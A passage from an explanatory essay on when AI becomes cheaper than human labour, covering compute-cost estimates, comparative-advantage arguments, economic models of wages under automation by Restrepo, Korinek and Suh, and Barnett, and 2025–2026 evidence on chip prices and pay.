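The critic also questioned the idea that using more computing power to run a model can make up for less training. If adopting AI is expensive, companies may want only models that are cheap to run, and a model that needs 100 times the thinking time might find few buyers even if it could do the work. This objection applies best to office work at ordinary wages. Companies would probably still pay for expensive thinking in AI research, where a good idea can be worth millions of dollars.

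### What the forecasts got wrong

The largest error was in the forecast of algorithmic progress, not in the running requirement or the formula. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found in 2026 that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective training compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, while it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and chip prices, but they expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and the improvement was closer to 200%, or 3-fold.

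Cotra based her figure mainly on one paper about image recognition, and wrote that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. When John Crox put newer figures into Davidson's model in 2025, it gave a date of 2030, just inside the range of the old brain-sized-computer forecasts, which Cotra had considered too early.

In Davidson's model, better algorithms let the same chips run more copies, so his running requirement, like his training requirement, falls every year after 2020.

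### The running requirement in dollars

A running requirement converts to an hourly cost in much the same way as chip-hours convert to the cost of a task:

cost per hour = (r / s) × p / u

where r is the running requirement, s is the speed of one chip, p is the rental price of a chip-hour and u is the share of paid-for time in which the chips are busy. A chip that does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is a convenient unit, and Davidson's 1.67 × 10¹⁶ then takes about 17 of them. At $3 an hour per chip they cost $50 an hour if they are always busy, and $100 if they are busy half the time.

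A professional with a loaded cost of $100 an hour would cost the same as the half-busy chips, and the average full-time private employee in the United States, at $54 an hour, would cost less. But this comparison is based on 2020 algorithms, which nobody would use to run an AI today. The next table keeps the chips half busy and applies six years of software progress, first at the rate the forecasters expected and then at the rate the 2026 review found.

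| Running requirement with 2020 algorithms | No software progress | 30% better each year | 3 times better each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | $10 an hour | $2 | $0.01 |
| 1.67 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | $100 an hour | $21 | $0.14 |
| 1.67 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | $1,000 an hour | $207 | $1.37 |

A tenfold change in the requirement changes the cost tenfold. With no software progress, the ratio of the AI's cost to the $100 professional's is 0.1 in the top row, 1 in the middle row and 10 in the bottom row. In the last column, the AI costs far less than the professional in every row. That column may be too optimistic, because the 3-fold figure measures the fall in the computing needed to train a model, and running costs may not have fallen as fast.

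Prices from 2026 offer a rough check. On the *TheoPhysEval* physics problems, GPT-6 Astra cost $2.33 for work that takes an expert up to about a day. At $3 an hour, $2.33 rents one chip for 47 minutes, enough for about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. That averages about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s over an eight-hour human day, or about 1/170 of Davidson's requirement. A 170-fold gain in six years is about 2.4-fold a year, between the two rates in the table.

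The check may underestimate the computing needed. If OpenAI's chips did five times as many operations per dollar, the figure would be 5 × 10¹⁴, still well below the requirement. It would be even higher if OpenAI sold the model below cost. The problems are also well defined, and an AI that had to do everything a physicist does might need much more computing. But for this kind of work, the running requirement seems to have been too high.

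Demand for AI could also make chips more expensive. If the rental price doubled to $6 an hour, the 17 chips would cost about $100 an hour even if they were never idle. The supply of chips would also limit how many copies could run. Each set of 17 chips, running day and night, could cover the hours of more than four full-time workers, so replacing a million workers would take about four million chips.

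### A forecast that makes running cost a condition

At least one forecast treats low running costs as unlikely. It lists the steps needed for transformative AI and gives each a probability. One step is for the cost of running AGI to fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person, which the forecast gives a 16% chance.

Its pessimism comes mostly from its estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. At 10²⁰, the chips would cost $300,000 an hour. The forecast allows that AGI might need 10,000 times less computing than a brain, but even that would be 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or $30 an hour with fully busy chips. Carlsmith's main range runs from 3 cents to $300 an hour at the same prices. A cost-parity clause can therefore delay AGI by decades or not at all depending on a disputed question in neuroscience, unless forecasters use evidence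 from AI itself. The cost of models that already do hours of skilled work is strong evidence against the 10²⁰ figure.

### GATE and the AI Futures Model

Newer models have moved further towards counting how many copies of an AI can run. GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, simulates how AI automation would affect the whole economy. A planner in the simulation decides how much to invest in computing power and how to divide it between training AI and running it. Training determines which tasks AI can do, and the computing power left for running it determines how much of that work it does. Running cost therefore limits the number of copies, but the model doesn't separately require AI to be cheaper than a person.

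That arrangement suits questions about growth better than a yes-or-no parity test would, because the amount of AI labour increases as AI gets cheaper and nothing special has to happen at a cost ratio of exactly 1. It is less convenient for estimating when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives, because someone would have to work out from the results when the last task became cheaper for machines to do than for people.

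The AI Futures Project's model mostly ignores the cost of running AI when it estimates when AI will be able to do all of a company's coding. It makes that estimate largely by extending METR's time horizons, which don't measure cost. Cost matters once the agents start work, because the model takes the company's computing power for running AI as an input, and this limits how many copies can run and how much coding they can do. A company whose agents needed ten times as much computing could reach the ability on the same date but get much less research out of it.

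## What happens to the comparison when wages move?

Suppose an AI does an accountant's work for $40 an hour, and accountants charge $60. If firms buy the AI instead of hiring, accountants who need work may accept $35, and the AI is no longer cheaper, though it hasn't changed. The AI's price can also rise as firms compete to rent the same chips. "More cheaply than human workers" compares two prices that affect each other, and the result depends largely on how scarce computing power is.

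### Work that AI does better and people do more cheaply

The usual argument that people will keep their work relies on comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others do by spending time on it, even if others do it better. Noah Smith's Noahpinion essay *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* describes an investor who types faster than his secretary. He still employs the secretary, because typing would take time he could spend making deals.

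Smith applies the idea to AI that is better than people at everything. In his example, a certain amount of computing power produces $1,000 of value in an hour of seeing patients or $2,000 in an hour of electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 of medical care in an hour, so the AI is five times as productive in medicine. If the doctor would produce $20 an hour as an engineer, the AI is 100 times as productive in engineering.

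If there isn't enough computing power for both jobs, engineering firms will pay up to $2,000 for it, so a hospital has to pay $2,000 to use it for care. Five hours of a human doctor's time provide the same care for $1,000, so the cost ratio is 2 and the hospital hires people. The price of computing power would be the same even if the chips cost almost nothing to make and run.

While computing power is scarce, AI may never do "every task" more cheaply than people at market prices, even if it does every task better. A forecaster who read the clause this way would have to say that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hadn't arrived even if machines were the best doctors and engineers.

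The comparative-advantage argument needs a limit that applies only to AI. Computing power is one, since human brains don't run on chips. But people also need energy and land, and AI's owners might bid up their price until people couldn't afford food. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but once motor vehicles arrived, people found better uses for the urban land and labour that horses needed. Noah Smith therefore thinks plentiful, well-paid jobs are possible but not guaranteed, and he favours some limit on data centres.

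### When computing power gets cheaper

A high price also gives companies a reason to make more chips. As the supply grows, engineering firms run out of work worth $2,000, and the price falls. Since the AI does the work of five doctors, a doctor who wants to compete can charge at most a fifth of the price of the computing power.

| Price of the computing power | Cost ratio if doctors still charge $200 | Hourly pay at which a doctor matches the AI |
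|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 2 | $400 |
| $1,000 | 1 | $200 |
| $100 | 0.1 | $20 |
| $10 | 0.01 | $2 |

In the bottom two rows, the ratio rises back to 1 if doctors accept the lower pay. If a $15 minimum wage prevents that in the last row, the AI stays cheaper, at a ratio of 0.13, and the doctors lose their jobs.

Doctors have a comparative advantage in medicine in every row. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) counters the argument by pointing out that comparative advantage means both sides gain from trade, but wages can still be too low to buy food.

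The disagreement is therefore about how cheap computing power will get. Smith thinks a richer society will keep finding valuable new uses for AI, which will keep the price of computing power up. He also points out that the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, expect computing power to earn very high returns at first, possibly for a long time, and then the same return as any other capital.

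### Wages tied to the price of chips

The long-run model in *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can do all useful work, including physical and social work, if it has enough computing power. It also assumes that computing power is limited at any moment but grows without end. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, which may be true of producing food and energy. Other work, perhaps including the arts and hospitality, is supplementary.

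In his model, chips eventually take on all bottleneck work, and a worker who competes with them earns

wage = A × CEU

where A is what one more unit of computing power adds to output, and CEU is the computing power it takes to replace the worker at the most demanding task that worker can do. If replacing a plumber takes ten chips and a chip earns $3 an hour, the plumber earns $30 an hour. If a chip earns 30 cents, the plumber earns $3. A doesn't fall to zero, because each extra chip goes on adding about the same amount to output. People who do supplementary work that AI never takes over earn less than the chips that could replace them would cost, or it would be worth using the chips.

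So the AI is cheaper than the plumber at easier tasks, such as writing the bill, equal in cost at the hardest one, and more expensive than people at the supplementary work they keep. Whether a cost ratio is exactly 1 or just under hardly matters elsewhere, but here it determines whether HLMI arrives. On a strict reading at market wages, it never does, even in an economy where AI does nearly everything.

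Restrepo explains why comparative advantage would not reserve some of the bottleneck work for people. If it did, AI's part would grow with the supply of chips while people's part stayed the same size, but the economy needs both to grow together. Chips therefore move into people's part too, much as a very large country that trades with a tiny one ends up making both goods and setting their relative price.

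A forecaster would see different things on the way to this outcome depending on whether chips or methods limit AI. If chips are the limit, AI can do a task before it is worth using chips on it. It takes over gradually once wages match the cost of the chips, and total wages rise throughout. If methods are the limit, chips are plentiful, so AI takes over a task as soon as it can do it, and pay for that work can drop suddenly. METR's software tasks, on which successful runs cost about 3% of human pay, look more like AI limited by methods. OpenAI's o3 puzzle run, at hundreds of times the human cost, looks more like AI limited by chips.

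*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) applies the model to tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, such as moving around and handling objects. If automating these tasks takes enough computing power, people could continue doing them for a very long time, and labour would keep a share of income. Restrepo's equations already let the cost of automation differ between tasks, although the paper presents this as relaxing an assumption that the cost is the same for all of them. The paper adds a reason to think that the last tasks to reach parity will be physical ones.

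### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh also rank tasks by the computing power they require, and assume that machines can do a steadily wider range of them. Unlike Restrepo, they let households decide how much to invest in capital, which includes machines of every kind. Automation makes labour less scarce and investment makes it scarcer, so wages depend on which happens faster.

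Labour loses its scarcity once the share of automated tasks reaches

(K/L) / (1 + K/L)

where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, in units that do equal amounts of an automated task. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, the threshold is 10/11, or 91%. The table applies their equations to that case, with the supply of capital fixed and tasks that can only partly substitute for one another (an elasticity of 0.5). A wage of 1 is the wage with no automation.

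| Tasks automated | Wage | Cost of a machine doing the same amount of work | Cost ratio on automated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | None available | None |
| 50% | 3.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 3.7 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 91% or more | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

Wages rise while people move to tasks that machines can't do, then fall as everyone crowds into the few that remain. On automated tasks, the cost of machines relative to people rises, because wages fall and the same capital is spread across more tasks. Machines are never cheaper than people at every task, because they can't do some tasks until automation is complete, and by then they cost the same as people.

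In a simulation where machines can do everything after 20 years, wages grow slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up. If full automation takes five years, they collapse after about three. More investment raises wages along the way but can't prevent the collapse at full automation. If hard tasks never run out and automation is slow enough, wages rise forever. In a mixed case, a burst of automation lowers wages, which start to recover around the ninth year.

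Korinek and Suh also consider jobs that society reserves for people, such as priests and judges. Enough of these could keep labour scarce and wages growing even if machines could do everything. The definition of HLMI leaves out tasks where being human is itself an advantage, so these jobs would not count towards it. But they would keep wages above the cost of machines, which would make machines strictly cheaper at every task that does count.

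### Is anything else scarce?

Restrepo concludes that total wages never fall below their level before AI, while wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model. The two results are compatible because Restrepo compares the future with an economy that has no computing power. In the table, the collapse takes wages from 4.7 back to 1, which is also the level with no automation. Workers today already benefit from a great deal of automation, and Korinek and Suh's simulations start with 61% of tasks automated, so wages could fall below today's level without contradicting Restrepo's result.

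The guarantee also requires computing power and human skill to be the only scarce resources. Restrepo argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and earn what they earned before. If they also needed land or minerals, they would have to outbid the AI economy for them. When Korinek and Suh give a fixed resource a 10% share of production in their model, wages peak after about ten years and eventually fall to the return on capital, even though machines can never do some tasks.

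Barnett builds his case on this kind of scarcity. In his basic model

wage = a · A · Lᵃ⁻¹ · Kᵇ

where L is labour, including AI that can replace people, K is capital, A is the level of technology (not Restrepo's A), and a and b measure how much labour and capital contribute. The next figures use a = 0.6. If AI multiplies labour 100-fold while capital stays the same, wages fall by 84%. If capital also grows 100-fold and nothing else is scarce, wages don't change. If land accounts for a tenth of output and can't grow, wages fall by 37%, and technology would have to improve by 58% to make up for it.

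Barnett thinks better technology could raise wages for many years after AI can do all work, but not indefinitely. Even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, which seems physically impossible. He guesses there is a one in three chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance that they do within 100. People could still live well on dividends or government payments.

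*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human checking of AI's work is what will stay scarce. That would support the wages of people who can do the checking, but an AI that needs their help doesn't meet HLMI's requirement that machines be "unaided".

### Which wage should the clause use?

A cost-parity clause can refer to wages in a stated year, wages at the time of the comparison, or the cost of keeping a worker alive. Suppose an AI system needs 20 chips to do an average person's work in 2040. If chips rent for $1 an hour, the system costs $20 an hour, and plentiful chips might have pushed the cost of labour down to $18 an hour by then. If chips rent for $3 an hour, the system costs $60 an hour, and scarce chips might have let the cost of labour rise to $75. If a person can live on $20 a day, subsistence costs $7,300 a year, or $3.65 for each of 2,000 working hours. All figures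 are in 2026 dollars.

| Human cost in the comparison | Cost ratio with plentiful chips | Cost ratio with scarce chips |
|---|---|---|
| Average full-time US employee in June 2026, $54 | 0.37 | 1.1 |
| Labour in 2040, $18 or $75 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Subsistence, $3.65 | 5.5 | 16 |

With plentiful chips, the system passes at 2026 wages and fails at 2040 wages. With scarce chips, the same system does the reverse.

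Employers pay the wages current at the time of the comparison, so those wages suit questions about who gets hired next month. They are a poor basis for a milestone. In the plentiful-chips column, AI has cut the cost of labour by two thirds, and under the clause that drop counts against parity having arrived. A forecaster would also have to predict wages, which depend on the AI whose arrival is being forecast.

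A clause could avoid this problem by fixing the wage at its level in a stated year. Davidson did something similar when he weighted each task by its economic value in 2020. If AI made translation almost free, translation would shrink to a tiny share of current spending, and AI that had automated all of it would seem to have automated very little. With 2020 weights, translation keeps its full share.

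Wages from a fixed year become less relevant over long periods. If pay grows 1% a year after inflation, labour that costs $54 an hour in 2026 will cost about $132 in 2116, the survey's date for full automation of labour (FAOL). A machine that costs $100 an hour would then be cheaper than a worker but still fail a test based on 2026 wages. Some jobs in 2116 will also have no 2026 wage to compare.

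Subsistence is usually the strictest standard, because an AI that costs less than subsistence is cheaper than anyone who has to live on their pay, however low wages fall. It is therefore the right test for Barnett's question of whether people could support themselves by working, but it is a poor guide to the large changes in employment that could come long before AI meets it. The standard can also change, since AI that competes for land could make food more expensive.

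The clause also has to specify how to price the machine. If the computing power in Smith's example costs $50 to make and run, the hospital's ratio is 0.05 at that cost and 2 at the market price. For HLMI, the cost of making and running the machine is also the better measure, set against wages in a stated year. This combination seems the most useful for a technical milestone, because neither figure changes when firms start buying the AI.

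### Chip prices and pay in 2025 and 2026

Evidence on chip scarcity is mixed. Epoch AI estimates that the global stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Yet the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from October 1, 2026 (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). Less than two months later, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. Another of its articles, *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, suggests that some start-ups had rented too many servers. The argument from comparative advantage requires chips to stay scarce for decades, and a few months of rental prices can't show whether they will.

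The number of copies is a more direct measure. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises an estimate that AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run 33 million to 171 million agents at once using frontier models, or billions using efficient open models. The world has more than three billion workers, so chips would be scarce if only frontier models could do the work, even though agents can work day and night, but they might not be if the efficient models could do it.

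Studies of pay disagree as well. In February 2026 the Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, found that wages in sectors exposed to AI had grown faster than the national average since late 2022. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) found that wages rose between 2019 and 2024 whatever an occupation's exposure, as CFO Dive reported. But the investment firm Apollo compared 321 US occupations and found that real wage growth was about 6.7% slower after 2023 in those where people actually use AI, according to Esther Smith (2026). Apollo found no measurable fall in the number of jobs.

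Changes in who has a job could explain part of the difference. The Dallas Fed also reported that young people were finding it harder to get work in exposed fields. If a team has eight people on $2,000 a week and two juniors on $1,000, average pay is $1,800. If the juniors leave and nobody replaces them, the average rises 11% without anyone getting a raise. So average pay can rise while the pay an employer would offer for a given job stays flat or falls. A JPMorgan strategist says in Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) that workers in exposed sectors are no longer demanding the wages they used to.

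These wage effects are small beside the fall in AI's price. If pay were 6.7% lower, a ratio of AI cost to human cost of 0.5 would rise to 0.54. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, US output is 32% higher by 2030 and pay for cognitive work is 11.5% below its path without AI, which would raise the same ratio to 0.56. A 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of running the AI would outweigh either change within weeks, unless most of the cost of using the AI is human checking.

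In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise as machines take over tasks, as long as people still have enough other tasks to do. Rising wages today are therefore consistent with either continued growth or a later collapse to the cost of a machine.
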